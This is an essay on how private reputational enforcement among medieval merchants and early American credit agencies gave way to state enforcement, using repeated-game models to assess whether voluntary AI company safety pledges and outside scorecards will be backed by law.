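# From private reputation to state enforcement: the historical record and what it predicts for AI safety pledges

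## Private reputation and state enforcement

Reputational enforcement means punishing a broken promise by making it known, so that other people refuse to deal with the offender or offer worse terms. Merchants, lenders and investors have relied on it for centuries, often with the help of a private body that kept the records. In several trades, the state later took over part of this work. AI companies now make public promises about how they will test, secure and withhold their models, and private groups score them on whether they keep them. Older scoring systems were often written into law. It is unclear whether the AI scores will be too, or whether they can last without legal duties behind them.

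The voluntary system for AI safety is only a few years old, and the scores so far are low. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. Four of the companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement ready. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on commitments they made in 2023. The scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, and the paper points out that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. Companies are still making new promises. Six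 US companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #83* (2026).

### What makes an order private

A private order is a set of rules that members of a trade, or other private bodies, make and enforce without a court or regulator. State enforcement is carried out by courts or public agencies that can compel payment, disclosure or a change of conduct.

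The power to compel makes much larger penalties possible. When a trade expels a cheat, the cheat loses at most their future business with its members. Courts can take more than that, as the economists Masten and Prüfer (2014) point out in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*. But judges usually come from outside the trade and are worse placed than its members to tell whether anyone broke the rules. Masten and Prüfer's model separates courts sharply from communities, but they warn against taking this division too literally, since real institutions resemble courts to varying degrees.

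The law professor Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, distinguishes formality from state power by asking where the coercion comes from. The American Arbitration Association is a private body with long rulebooks and a code of ethics, and people hire its arbitrators to stay out of court. Yet its work depends on the state, because courts enforce the contracts under which people agree to arbitrate. Richman classes such arrangements as operating in the "shadow of the law".

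The cattle ranchers of Shasta County, California, had no rulebook. They followed their own customs instead of the county's property law and dealt with offenders through gossip and exclusion. Richman calls such cases "order without law," a phrase borrowed from Robert Ellickson, the legal scholar who studied the ranchers.

Trade associations for diamonds, grain and cotton are harder to classify. Like the American Arbitration Association, they have arbitrators, written rules and deadlines. But a member who defies a ruling faces expulsion, which other merchants take as a sign that the member can't be trusted, and the resulting loss of business is the real sanction. Richman thinks these associations exist mainly to save on the cost of enforcement, with better judging as a secondary benefit. Legal scholars had tended to explain them by their quick, cheap and expert judging.

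One of Richman's smaller examples, Seafax, is probably the closest to what the AI scorers do. The company compiles the payment histories of wholesale fish buyers. Sellers read them and decide for themselves whether to ship, and nobody coordinates the punishment. Similarly, a group that grades AI developers can publish its scorecard but then has to hope that customers, employees, investors or officials will act on it.

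### The game behind reputation

Economists explain reputational enforcement with a repeated game, a model in which people face the same choice over and over. Suppose a trader earns 1 in each round of honest dealing and a larger amount, a, in a round when they cheat. The trader values each later round at a fraction d of the one before it, with d between 0 and 1. This fraction is high for a patient trader who expects to stay in business and low for one who is desperate, short-sighted or about to leave. If the trader cheats, there is a probability p that the news spreads and ends all later trade. Otherwise trade continues as before.

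A trader who stays honest forever earns 1 now plus a stream of future rounds. That stream is d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). A trader who cheats once earns a now and keeps the future stream only with probability 1 − p. Honesty is the better choice when

1 + d/(1 − d) ≥ a + (1 − p) × d/(1 − d)

and, after canceling what appears on both sides, when

p × d/(1 − d) ≥ a − 1.

On the left is the future trade that the cheat can expect to lose. On the right is the extra money from cheating. (Planning to cheat in every round doesn't change the condition. A trader who gets away with it is back at the starting point, facing the same choice with the same odds.)

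Take a = 3, so that cheating brings in 2 more than honest dealing. With d = 0.9, all future trade is worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 today, and p has to be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. The trader stays honest even if news of a cheat spreads only one time in four. With d = 0.7, future trade is worth only about 2.33, and p has to be at least 0.86, so the news has to spread about six times in seven. Once d falls below two-thirds, future trade is worth less than the 2 gained by cheating, and reputation can't keep the trader honest even if everybody hears about every cheat.

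The size of the temptation matters just as much. If a rises to 5 while d stays at 0.7, the condition requires a p of 1.71, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. A reputation system that has worked well for years can therefore fail suddenly when the temptation grows large enough, even if record-keeping has not worsened.

The probability p combines three steps. Somebody has to notice the breach, word of it has to spread, and the people who hear it have to stop dealing with the offender, which may leave them worse off. If each step happens four times in five, p is only about 0.51. That is more than enough to deter the patient trader above but far too little to deter the impatient one. A public scorecard helps people notice breaches and spread word of them, but it does much less to make them stop dealing with the offender, so wide publicity for a low grade is not evidence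 of a high p.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that self-interested people who keep changing partners can still sustain cooperation, because cheating one partner brings sanctions from others. In one of Kandori's examples, this works even when each person knows only their own experience. That seems difficult for real people, however. When experimenters tested it in the laboratory, a cooperative norm emerged with practice among players in fixed pairs, but not among players matched at random. Traders who rarely meet the same partner twice probably need someone to keep and share a record of past conduct. In the usual account of the medieval fairs, private judges did this.

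### Distance, courts and the record keeper

In the simple game, p is fixed. In Masten and Prüfer's version, it depends on who is dealing with whom. They place traders around a circle, where distance can represent geography or differences in knowledge, resources or kinship. Traders who are closer together meet more often and hear more of each other's news. If distant deals are more valuable (as they may be when each side has something the other lacks), the temptation to cheat grows with distance while the expected punishment shrinks. Traders deal honestly up to the distance at which the temptation outweighs the expected punishment. Beyond that distance they don't deal at all, because each expects the other to cheat.

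In the model, courts work the same for neighbors and strangers, but they are expensive and sometimes rule wrongly. They deter cheating only if two conditions hold. The victim's expected damages must cover the cost of suing, or the victim won't sue. The damages and legal costs the cheat expects to pay must also at least equal the gain from cheating. Small deals fail the first condition, so communities tend to do best with low-value transactions and courts with high-value ones. There can be a range in between that neither can secure alone.

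A penalty is easy to add to the simpler game. Let q be the chance that a court or agency establishes the breach, and F the fine. Honesty now requires

p × d/(1 − d) + q × F ≥ a − 1.

If p is 0.5, reputation provides about 1.17 of the 2 needed to deter the impatient trader with d = 0.7 and a = 3. If the state establishes the breach half the time, a fine of about 1.67 makes up the rest. Without reputation, the fine would have to be 4.

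Private reputation and state enforcement complement each other up to a point. Masten and Prüfer find that community sanctions widen the range of deals that courts can support, but that courts weaken community sanctions. Once good courts are available, some people will deal with a known cheat because they can sue if they are cheated. The cheat therefore keeps more future business, and reputation deters less. In the simple game, this is a fall in p. The result comes from a theoretical model in which all reports are truthful, and the size of the effect in any real trade is an open question. It still means that a legal duty may partly replace existing private pressure, so adding their separate effects will tend to overstate the combined effect.

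Truthful reporting is a large assumption, because whoever keeps the records can also cheat. A record keeper might take money to bury a bad report, or threaten an honest trader with a false one. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit 2001) examines whether a profit-seeking private intermediary can help traders who have no courts and too little information about one another. Under certain conditions it can, and the traders are better off than they would be without it, but the outcome still falls short of what would be best for society. The same worry about cheating applies to any credit bureau, rating agency or auditor paid by the people who use its judgments or the people it judges.

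### Four functions that a state can absorb

Absorption means that the state takes over a function that a private order used to perform. The state can absorb four functions: making the rule, judging whether somebody broke it, punishing the breach, and supervising whoever judges or keeps the records. When people say that "the state took over" a trade's private enforcement, they could mean any of the four, and they often don't say which.

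Imagine an association of grain dealers that writes its own delivery terms, arbitrates disputes, and expels members who refuse to pay. A legislature could replace the delivery terms with a statute and leave the arbitrators to apply it. Or the association could keep writing the terms while a public court decides whether the grain arrived late. The arbitrators could also keep deciding disputes, with a court making the loser pay if the winner can't collect. Ordinary commercial arbitration works more or less this way today. Finally, the state could leave all of these functions with the association and appoint an inspector to check that its arbitrators are honest and its records accurate.

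Dealers keep control of their own standards if an inspector visits once a year, but they lose it if a statute sets the delivery terms, even if the same arbitrators still hear their disputes.

Several of the historical cases end in a hybrid regime, in which private bodies judge or inspect while the state licenses, supervises or backs them. Auditing is the clearest example, since private firms still examine companies' accounts and a public overseer now examines the firms. In credit reporting, private bureaus still hold the files, but a statute governs how they may use them. Bond rating agencies went on publishing their opinions, and public rules gave those opinions legal consequences that the agencies could not have created themselves.

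The same four questions apply to AI. At present, developers mostly write their own safety rules, outside groups judge whether they follow them, and whoever reads the results decides whether to punish violations. A legislature could let each developer choose what to promise and fine those that break their promises. The state would then do the judging and punishing, while developers would still write the rules.

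### The choice of cases

Richman observes that many private enforcement systems have survived in rich countries with working courts, although most scholars have treated private enforcement as a stage before law, useful only until reliable public courts arrive and quickly replace it. A history made up only of famous state takeovers would repeat that mistake. Merchant law, credit reporting and auditing were chosen as well-known shifts toward the state, and they differ in which functions moved. Bond ratings are an example of the state using private judgments for its own purposes. The diamond trade, the nuclear power industry and the chemical industry form a comparison group, since each kept a private order going alongside the state. Without that group, nobody could tell whether the pressures that seem to have caused the shifts were also present in trades where no shift took place. Because these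 are a handful of cases picked for being informative, they can show how enforcement moves to the state and what tends to come first, but not the odds that it will happen in any particular trade.

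## Merchant law: from fair courts to the common law

Medieval merchants often sold goods on credit to foreigners they might never see again. According to a well-known account, they managed this without help from a ruler by writing their own commercial law, judging one another's disputes and shunning anyone who ignored a ruling. This law is called the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*. Benson (2010), an economist who defends the account, calls the law "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced" and thinks it governed virtually all commerce in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century.

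The surviving court records suggest that merchant law mixed private and public authority, rather than being a purely private order that states later absorbed. In the thirteenth century, merchants helped to judge cases at the fairs, but lords and towns were already seizing goods and jailing debtors. Between about 1600 and 1893, England's central courts and Parliament mainly took over making the rules and much of the judging.

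### Courts at the fairs

For much of the thirteenth century, Europe's most important international market was a cycle of fairs in Champagne, east of Paris. Flemish and French traders brought cloth and wool, and Italian and Provençal merchants brought spices and luxuries. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns, and each ran for about six weeks.

A merchant with a grievance at the Champagne fairs could choose among several courts, as Edwards and Ogilvie show in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011). The counts of Champagne had their own judges, and by the 1170s they had appointed fair-wardens to police the fairs. By the 1220s the wardens ran a court for the whole of each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could complain about unpaid debts. Two religious houses and the mayors of three of the towns also held courts. One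 of the houses, a priory, had so much business that its court customarily sat until midnight on its last day.

By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Their court met three times a day and was supposed to allow adjournments of only one day. But a reform plan from around 1315–22 included a call for merchants' cases to move faster, so the court can't always have been quick.

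The best English records come from St. Ives in Huntingdonshire, where the abbot of Ramsey held a fair every Easter. *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs 2002) examines its court rolls, fourteen of which survive from between 1270 and 1324. The abbot's steward presided, but he often left the decision to the merchants present. In 1311, for example, a case depended on whether servants could swear that certain goods belonged to their master. The court called together all the merchants at the fair, English and foreign, and they said the servants could.

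Cases could be over in days. In 1293 a man acting for a London cloth merchant claimed £11 from William Martin. Two days later Martin came back with a written receipt, which Sachs thinks was forged. The plaintiff asked for a jury to investigate the receipt. Martin replied that nobody could contest another person's deed, and the court agreed. Martin went free, and the plaintiff paid a fine.

Towns held similar sessions, known as piepowder courts after the dusty feet of traveling traders. According to *Market Courts and Lex Mercatoria in Late Medieval England*, Ipswich and Bristol ran them on fair days and applied merchant law in the ordinary town court the rest of the year.

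Staple courts sat in the towns through which English wool exports had to pass. Under a statute of 1353, merchants elected the mayor who presided, and he applied the law merchant instead of the common law. Creditors could also register a debt before the mayor, which let them have a defaulting debtor arrested and his property seized without first proving the debt at trial. These courts may have drawn business away from the fairs. *A Glimpse at the Local Courts* (2018), a lecture outline from the Ames Foundation, suggests their rise as one possible reason the St. Ives court declined in the fourteenth century.

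### A judge who cannot force anyone to pay

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents the best-known model of how merchants could have upheld agreements without force. In the model, news of cheating doesn't spread by itself. Traders all cheat if left to themselves, because they never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about anyone else's past deals.

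The model then adds a judge, who keeps records but has no power to collect a debt. Each round of trade goes as follows.

1. Before dealing, each trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two then trade. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns a larger amount, a, and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything.
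3. The victim of a cheat can appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only after having paid for the query in step 1.
4. The judge, who in this version never makes a mistake, awards the victim J.
5. The cheat either pays or refuses.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge puts the unpaid judgment on record permanently.

Traders deal honestly when both have queried the judge and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they refuse to trade, so a cheat who ignores a judgment never does business again. The query is worth its fee because a trader who skips it can't appeal to the judge, and any partner would take advantage of that.

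Milgrom and colleagues prove that traders will keep to these rules when certain conditions hold. Let f stand for what it costs the cheat to pay the judgment J. This can be more than J, since a merchant may have to sell land or stock at a loss to raise the money. As before, d measures the trader's patience. The conditions are

(1 − Q) × d/(1 − d) ≥ f ≥ a − 1, and J ≥ C.

The left side is the value of the future trade that a cheat keeps by paying the award, minus query fees. It has to be at least f, the cost of paying, or the cheat will refuse to pay. That cost has to be at least a − 1, the extra money from cheating, or it would be profitable to cheat and then pay. The award also has to cover the cost of the appeal, or victims won't report the cheating.

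In one of the paper's examples, a query costs half the profit from an honest deal (Q = 0.5), an appeal costs all of it (C = 1), and cheating pays three times as much as honesty (a = 3). Any payment loses half its value before it reaches the victim, so an award of 1 costs the cheater 2. That cancels the extra 2 from cheating, and the victim gets just enough to cover the appeal. Future trade must also be worth at least 2, which it is if d = 0.8, since 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2.

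With d = 0.7, future trade is worth only about 1.17, and the system breaks down. If the query cost 0.1 instead of 0.5, future trade would be worth 2.1, which is just enough to sustain the system. The term 1 − Q replaces p, the chance in the simple game that a cheat loses all later trade, so a record that takes half of everyone's profits deters cheating no better than free gossip that gets through half the time.

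In an extension of the model, a dishonest judge threatens to report an honest trader as a defaulter unless the trader pays a bribe. Traders can resist this if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time. They refuse and sit out one round, and the judge loses a fee. Refusing requires more patience, so with the numbers above, d would have to be at least 0.83 instead of 0.8. Milgrom and colleagues think the hardest case to prevent is a judge who takes money from a real defaulter to hide an unpaid judgment, because both of them gain from it.

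Milgrom and colleagues argue that states replaced this system because state enforcement was cheaper. A state can seize a debtor's property or jail the debtor, so merchants no longer have to keep paying for information about one another. In their example, query fees take half of all profits even though nobody ever cheats. Dropping these fees saves a society more as trade grows, and trade grew a great deal in the late Middle Ages. On this view, states made existing enforcement cheaper rather than introducing enforcement for the first time. The argument assumes that public courts cost about as much to run as private ones and that rulers can collect taxes efficiently. Milgrom and colleagues add that a full comparison would also have to account for corrupt officials.

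### Who held the power

The model works no matter who appoints the judge, and Milgrom and colleagues accept that a local official could serve as one. The model also assumes that nobody can force a cheat to pay, which is much harder to reconcile with the records.

The fair-wardens of Champagne were officers of the count and, after 1285, of the king of France. Losing parties could appeal their rulings to higher princely courts. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the fairs had no private judges, although they expect reputation mattered there as it does everywhere.

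At St. Ives, the abbot held the fair under a royal charter of 1110. His men seized the goods of defendants who didn't appear and took those who lost to jail, and the fines went into his treasury. People who wanted to settle out of court needed permission and usually had to pay for it. When a merchant named Simon Dederic thought the court had wronged him in 1315, he sued the abbot in the Court of King's Bench. Benson has written that the threat of ostracism backed the decisions of merchant courts, but Sachs found no organized ostracism in the St. Ives rolls. Some defendants appear in the rolls repeatedly, so they presumably kept trading.

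The merchants' part in judging was not a special privilege either, since the people under a lord's jurisdiction also gave the judgments in an ordinary manor court. Sachs cites a land dispute of 1249 in which "the whole court" decided on oath who had the better right. He suggests thinking of St. Ives as a lord's court that happened to deal mostly with trade.

These courts had much more trouble with debtors who had gone home. From about 1260, the Champagne wardens wrote to the authorities wherever the debtor was, asking them to collect the money or send the debtor back. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided there was no debt, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants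 of London. Authorities abroad often stalled, and those in London put the wardens off for seven years.

The fairs had flourished for some eighty years before the wardens began using bans to collect merchants' debts. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that a debtor who fled could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs forever, and that most merchants had too much to lose by doing so. Losing access to the fairs is very close to the punishment in Milgrom and colleagues' model. The courts jailed debtors who stayed or came back, or seized their property, and the threat of losing future trade deterred others from fleeing.

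The model also leaves out the risk that a ruler strong enough to make debtors pay could rob the creditors as well. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, French royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the Champagne fairs and sold their goods for the king's benefit. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99, and to 1,760 by about 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy for the initial collapse.

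Historians also reject the idea that merchants across Europe shared one body of law. Sachs, in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006), challenges a history that advocates of corporate self-regulation have used to argue that global companies should write their own law. In his work on St. Ives, he found that commercial customs differed from town to town and fair to fair. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, "law merchant" in medieval documents usually means a few rules about quick hearings and acceptable proof. Kadens, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), argues that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes, and that merchants didn't need a universal custom. Kadens had already argued in 2004 that merchants' customs might not have worked at all without public power behind them.

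### Slow payers and their creditors

Merchants might still have relied mainly on reputation to enforce agreements, with the courts as a last resort. Kadens (2015), in *Pre-Modern Credit Networks and the Limits of Reputation*, tests this against records of lending between about 1200 and 1650. Coins were scarce, so nearly everybody bought on credit. One firm of English wool merchants sold on credit in eleven of every twelve transactions mentioned in its letters and accounts.

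Borrowers often paid late, and lenders kept lending to them. In medieval Genoa, merchants paid four-month promissory notes an average of five months late. A cheese seller in fourteenth-century Prato waited two years for a customer to pay, cut the debt in half, waited eight more months, and then sold the same customer roof tiles on credit. A Parisian goldsmith whose creditors took him to a church court sixteen times still had good credit.

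In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge reports only whether a trading partner has an unpaid judgment. Real debtors sometimes paid late or paid only part of what they owed. Kadens finds that debtors who admitted a debt and kept paying a little at a time could keep a good name, while those who denied the debt lost theirs. Lenders also seem to have checked less than the model requires. Around 1260, the town of Northampton made a rule that anyone giving credit at a fair should first find out how the borrower had treated the last creditor. The town probably would not have needed this rule if lenders were already checking.

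Creditors demanded guarantors and pledges, and they went to court. In Newmarket, 85% of the suits in the local court between 1399 and 1413 were about debt, and about a third of those were settled privately before trial. Creditors often sued just to pressure a debtor. In Prato, shopkeepers sometimes recovered as much as 99% of what customers owed them, but the town also had stiff legal penalties for default.

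The closest thing to an organized boycott came from the Church. A creditor could pay a small fee to have a debtor summoned before a church court, which excommunicated those who failed to appear. If the debt remained unpaid, the court ordered neighbors not to eat, work, trade or even chat with the debtor, and threatened to excommunicate them too if they disobeyed. Getting people to stop dealing with an offender is the hardest step in reputational enforcement, and in this case it required a threat from a public authority. Even this threat had limited effect, since parishes in mid-fifteenth-century Flanders, with at most a couple of hundred people each, had an average of about 36 excommunicated members.

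Kadens calls this argument preliminary, and much of the evidence comes from individual lenders who may not have been typical. Still, the trend over time fits it fairly well. As chains of credit grew longer and less personal in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, people sued each other over debts more often. In Masten and Prüfer's model, courts also matter more as traders grow further apart. In a summary of the article, *What Kept Pre-Modern Credit Networks Afloat?*, Kadens writes that reputation helped the system along but "could not manage it alone".

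### What the defenders say

The economic historian Avner Greif argues that medieval courts could use force, but local interests controlled them and they had little reason to treat foreigners fairly. Merchants dealt with this by holding whole communities responsible. If a trader from Florence cheated someone from London and the Florentine court did nothing, the London court would seize the goods of any Florentine it could find. Florence then had to choose between doing justice and giving up trade with London. Greif calls this the community responsibility system and regards the Champagne fairs as a leading example.

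Edwards and Ogilvie object that the count's officials imposed the Champagne bans, and that the bans hit merchants from whichever place had refused to enforce a debt. That explains why the wardens threatened Londoners over a Florentine's debt. They also point out that only the Italians and Provençals ever had their own representatives at the fairs with power to judge disputes, and neither group had them before 1245. These are good reasons to doubt that merchant communities ran the system. The threat still works much as Greif describes, since it punishes innocent traders to put pressure on their government.

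Greif's other well-known case, the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, is about reputation among merchants who lived far apart. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* uses these traders to argue that private enforcement can extend beyond small, close-knit groups to large numbers of people over long distances, if their network has the right shape.

Benson cites Greif's evidence that traders had a "merchants' law". Another defense of the law merchant, *One More Time With Feeling*, rejects both the charge that it is a myth and the claim that private arbitration always depends on the state. The defenders are right that merchants invented much of their own practice, including their credit instruments, and often judged one another's disputes. But the evidence from Champagne and St. Ives counts heavily against the view that the fairs generally relied on private enforcement.

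A later essay by Sachs, *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2013), seems closest to the evidence. It describes a court at St. Ives that used both the threat of a bad reputation and the power to coerce, and that was faster and more flexible than the king's courts. In modern terms this was a hybrid regime, in which some of the rules came from custom, merchants did some of the judging, the abbot punished offenders, and royal judges heard complaints about the abbot.

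### The bill of exchange reaches the common law

English judges adopted the law merchant over a longer period than the traditional account suggests. That account, as Cole (2019) describes it in *The Long Convergence*, places the adoption at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The history of one instrument shows how the process worked.

A bill of exchange is a written order from one person to another to pay a third. Italian merchants began to use bills in the thirteenth century and English merchants in the fifteenth. Suppose an English trader has sold wool at Calais and wants the money at home. The trader hands the proceeds to another English merchant who needs cash to buy goods in Flanders. In return, that merchant writes a bill ordering an agent in London to pay the trader, so nobody has to carry coins across the sea. A promissory note is simpler, since the person who writes it promises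 to pay.

Both became more useful once people could pass them on. A merchant who held a bill could indorse it, by signing the back, and use it to pay somebody else. The common law made this difficult because a creditor generally couldn't transfer the right to sue for a debt. Merchants took disputes over bills to town courts, the Court of Admiralty or arbitrators. From about 1600 the common-law courts heard them too, at first treating the rules on bills as a custom that bound merchants. In *Sarsfield v Witherly* (1689) the defendant argued that he was a gentleman, not a merchant. He lost because the judges held that drawing a bill made him a merchant for that purpose.

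Promissory notes met more resistance. In *Clerke v Martin* (1702), Chief Justice John Holt refused to let a creditor sue on a note as if it were a bill. The creditor could still sue for the money he had lent and use the note as evidence, but this didn't help anyone who had taken a note from its first owner as payment. Holt complained that Lombard Street, where London's bankers worked, was trying to give laws to Westminster Hall, where the judges sat.

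Holt did ask merchants about it. In *Buller v Crips* the following year, he reported that two leading London merchants had told him they had been using such notes for about thirty years and regarded them as bills of exchange. He still refused to treat the notes as bills, and Parliament overruled him with a statute of 1704, which made notes transferable in the same way as bills and let the holder of a note sue its signer. Merchants had made this rule by their own practice, but they could not count on a court to enforce it until Parliament acted.

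Lord Mansfield, chief justice of the King's Bench from 1756 to 1788, was much friendlier to commerce. He asked special juries of London merchants how their trade worked and turned their answers into law that bound everyone. In *Miller v Race* (1758), a robber had stolen a banknote from the mail, and an innkeeper had later accepted it in good faith. Mansfield's court held that the innkeeper could keep it, because banknotes pass as money and trade would suffer if people had to investigate where each one came from.

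Once the judges had settled a point, merchants could no longer change it by giving evidence of a different custom. *Edie v East India Company* (1761) was about a bill whose holder had signed it over to a named person without adding the words "or order". After hearing merchants testify, a jury found that the person couldn't pass the bill on. Mansfield's court ordered a new trial because earlier decisions had established the opposite. Mansfield said he should not have admitted the merchants' evidence. After that, merchants could shape the law only where it was still unsettled.

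Courts continued to recognize new commercial practices. In *Goodwin v Robarts* (1875), judges relied on financial market practice to treat certificates for a foreign government's bonds as transferable like banknotes. By then the law on bills was spread across more than two thousand reported cases. Mackenzie Chalmers, a lawyer, condensed it into the Bills of Exchange Act of 1882, which covers bills, checks and promissory notes. He also drafted the Sale of Goods Act of 1893. Both acts keep the law merchant in force on matters they don't cover.

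The legal right to sue everyone who had signed a bill made it safer to accept one from a stranger. Milgrom and colleagues used roughly this saving to explain why states replaced private judges. Reputation still mattered, because the right to sue somebody with no money is worth very little, and lenders wanted to know who had signed.

### Private judges with public force

Merchants never stopped using arbitrators, private judges whom both sides agree to accept, but a loser could ignore the decision. An English statute of 1698 let people agree to have a court adopt their submission to arbitration as its own order. Anyone who then defied the arbitrator's award was in contempt and could go to jail.

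For international trade, the main instrument is the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty with more than 170 member states. It requires their courts to send a dispute to arbitration if the parties have validly agreed to arbitrate, and to enforce awards made in other countries. If a Brazilian exporter wins an award in London against a buyer in Singapore who won't pay, the exporter can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in Singapore, or in any other member state where the buyer owns something, and ask the court to enforce it.

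The court can refuse enforcement only for a few reasons, for example if the agreement to arbitrate was invalid, the loser did not receive proper notice of the case, the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement, or enforcement would conflict with the country's public policy. A mistake about the facts or the law is not one of these reasons, so the arbitrators' decision on the merits is usually final.

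Some lawyers see modern arbitration as the return of the medieval law merchant. *Foundation Myth as legal formant* (Foster 2005) retells their version as a fairy tale in which merchants live happily under their own law until the nation-state suppresses it, and centuries later it revives. Judging has returned to private hands, since the parties choose who decides their case and can often choose the rules as well. Punishment, however, now depends more on the state. Most commercial arbitrators have no power over the loser once the case is over, unlike the diamond dealers' associations, which can expel a member who defies a ruling. Arbitrators rely on courts to seize property, and those courts now have to act on awards from abroad, whereas the wardens of Champagne could only write to London and threaten its merchants.

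## Credit reporting: from private files to the Fair Credit Reporting Act

In the early nineteenth century, storekeepers from all over the United States traveled to New York each spring and fall to buy stock on credit. Wholesalers could sue over unpaid bills, but suing often failed to recover the money, so they wanted to know in advance who was likely to pay. Private companies began selling that information in the 1840s, and later companies kept files on nearly every American who borrowed. In 1970, Congress regulated these companies through the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave people rights over their files but let lenders decide how to treat borrowers with bad records.

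### Lewis Tappan's ledgers

A storekeeper unknown in New York usually brought letters of recommendation from a clergyman, lawyer or banker. Such letters were easy to get. Lewis Tappan, who ran a silk wholesaling business with his brother, lost a great deal of money by trusting them, as Lauer (2008) recounts in *The Good Consumer*, a history of American credit reporting.

Large firms could send their own investigators. From 1829 the London bank Baring Brothers paid a retired Boston lawyer to travel between Maine and Louisiana asking about local businesses, but few firms could afford this. According to Financial History (2017), some New York wholesalers formed a Merchants Vigilance Association and shared the cost of one traveling reporter, but it did not last long.

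Tappan nearly went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1837, and in 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency. He recruited correspondents who lived near the storekeepers, finding some of them through his fellow abolitionists. Most were lawyers, including Abraham Lincoln. Instead of paying them, the agency sent them local debt collection work. It had more than 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s.

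Clerks in New York copied the correspondents' reports into large ledgers. Wholesalers, bankers and insurers paid a subscription based on their annual sales, and could then ask about as many people as they liked. A subscriber had to come to the office, where a clerk read the entry aloud from behind a screened counter. Subscribers could take notes but couldn't have a copy. The agency had fewer than 50 subscribers in its first year and nearly 2,000 by 1851.

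In April 1852 the ledger described Oliver Hutchins, a New York shoe dealer, as a "hard scrubbing", industrious man who had been in business for ten years, owned real estate and had no debts. Reports like this covered what lenders later called the three C's (character, capacity and capital), where capacity meant experience and business ability. Hutchins later failed several times, but his reports stayed fairly sympathetic because he tried to repay his creditors. The medieval lenders that Kadens studied had treated slow payers much the same way.

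Olegario's *A Culture of Credit* (2006) follows the two largest agencies and treats them as a response to unequal information, since a storekeeper knew far more about his own finances than a distant wholesaler did. Tappan claimed to be doing only what merchants already did, on a larger scale. But the scale made a big difference, because a storekeeper in Illinois who cheated one New York wholesaler could now expect the others to find out. This raised p, the chance that a trader who cheats loses all later business. As in the fish trade, each seller decided alone whether to refuse such a trader.

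Subscribers disliked having to visit the office. In 1857 Tappan's main rival, Bradstreet, published a book of coded ratings for 17,000 businesses. The Mercantile Agency, soon to be called R.G. Dun, followed in 1859 with its own book, which came with a lock. By 1886 Dun was rating a million businesses and individuals.

### Errors, secrecy and libel

Critics of the agencies complained that unpaid work attracted inexperienced lawyers and people with grudges. Subscribers also wanted better reports. In 1896 credit managers at wholesalers and manufacturers formed the National Association of Credit Men. Olegario writes in *Birth of the Credit Man, 1890-1920* that the association pressed businesses to be more open about their finances and encouraged competing firms to share debtors' payment records. It also asked Dun and Bradstreet to improve, but both rebuffed it. In a 1900 survey, the association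 found that nearly 60% of the two agencies' reports contained no financial statement or one more than a year old.

The merchants in the ledgers had even less influence. Some suspected that an agency would give them a poor rating if they refused to subscribe. This resembles the dishonest judge's threat in Milgrom and colleagues' model. Others sued for libel, as John and Horace Beardsley of Norwalk, Ohio, did in 1851 after a correspondent reported that John's wife was about to seek a divorce and alimony, which would probably ruin the business. The agency's new head, Benjamin Douglass, spent twenty days in jail rather than name his correspondents in the town. The Beardsleys won, but in 1870 the Supreme Court reversed the decision on a technicality.

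Other courts protected the agencies more directly, through a rule called conditional privilege, which Ullman (1971) examines in *Liability of Credit Bureaus after the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. If one merchant asks another about a third and gets an honest but mistaken answer, the third must prove malice to win a defamation suit. Most American courts extended this rule to agencies that answered such questions for money. Carelessness usually wasn't enough, and malice is hard to prove against a large company that has never dealt with the person it reported on.

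The privilege covered reports only to people with a legitimate interest in them, such as a possible creditor, so it gave agencies a legal reason to keep their files secret. (AI trackers, by contrast, publish their scores, so a developer can at least read its own and object.)

Courts argued that few people would supply information without the privilege, but Ullman doubts this. In 1908 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, denied the privilege to profit-making agencies in an Australian case. Agencies in Britain and Canada grew anyway. Retail Credit Company also grew, though it was based in Georgia, where bureaus were liable for simple negligence. By about 1970 it had files on 45 million Americans. Its growth is weaker evidence, because the company could presumably still claim the privilege when people sued it in other states.

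### Files on consumers

Local merchants set up consumer credit bureaus in the late nineteenth century to pool what they knew about their customers. *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America* (Hunt, 2005) describes how these small cooperatives became a national industry. Unlike Tappan's agency, which relied on the opinions of local lawyers, the bureaus relied mainly on their members' account records. A trade association founded in 1906 created common formats so that bureaus in different cities could buy reports from each other. The association had fewer than 100 member bureaus in 1916 and about 1,600 in 1955. By 1960 its members claimed to cover every consumer who borrowed, and they were still using filing cabinets and telephones.

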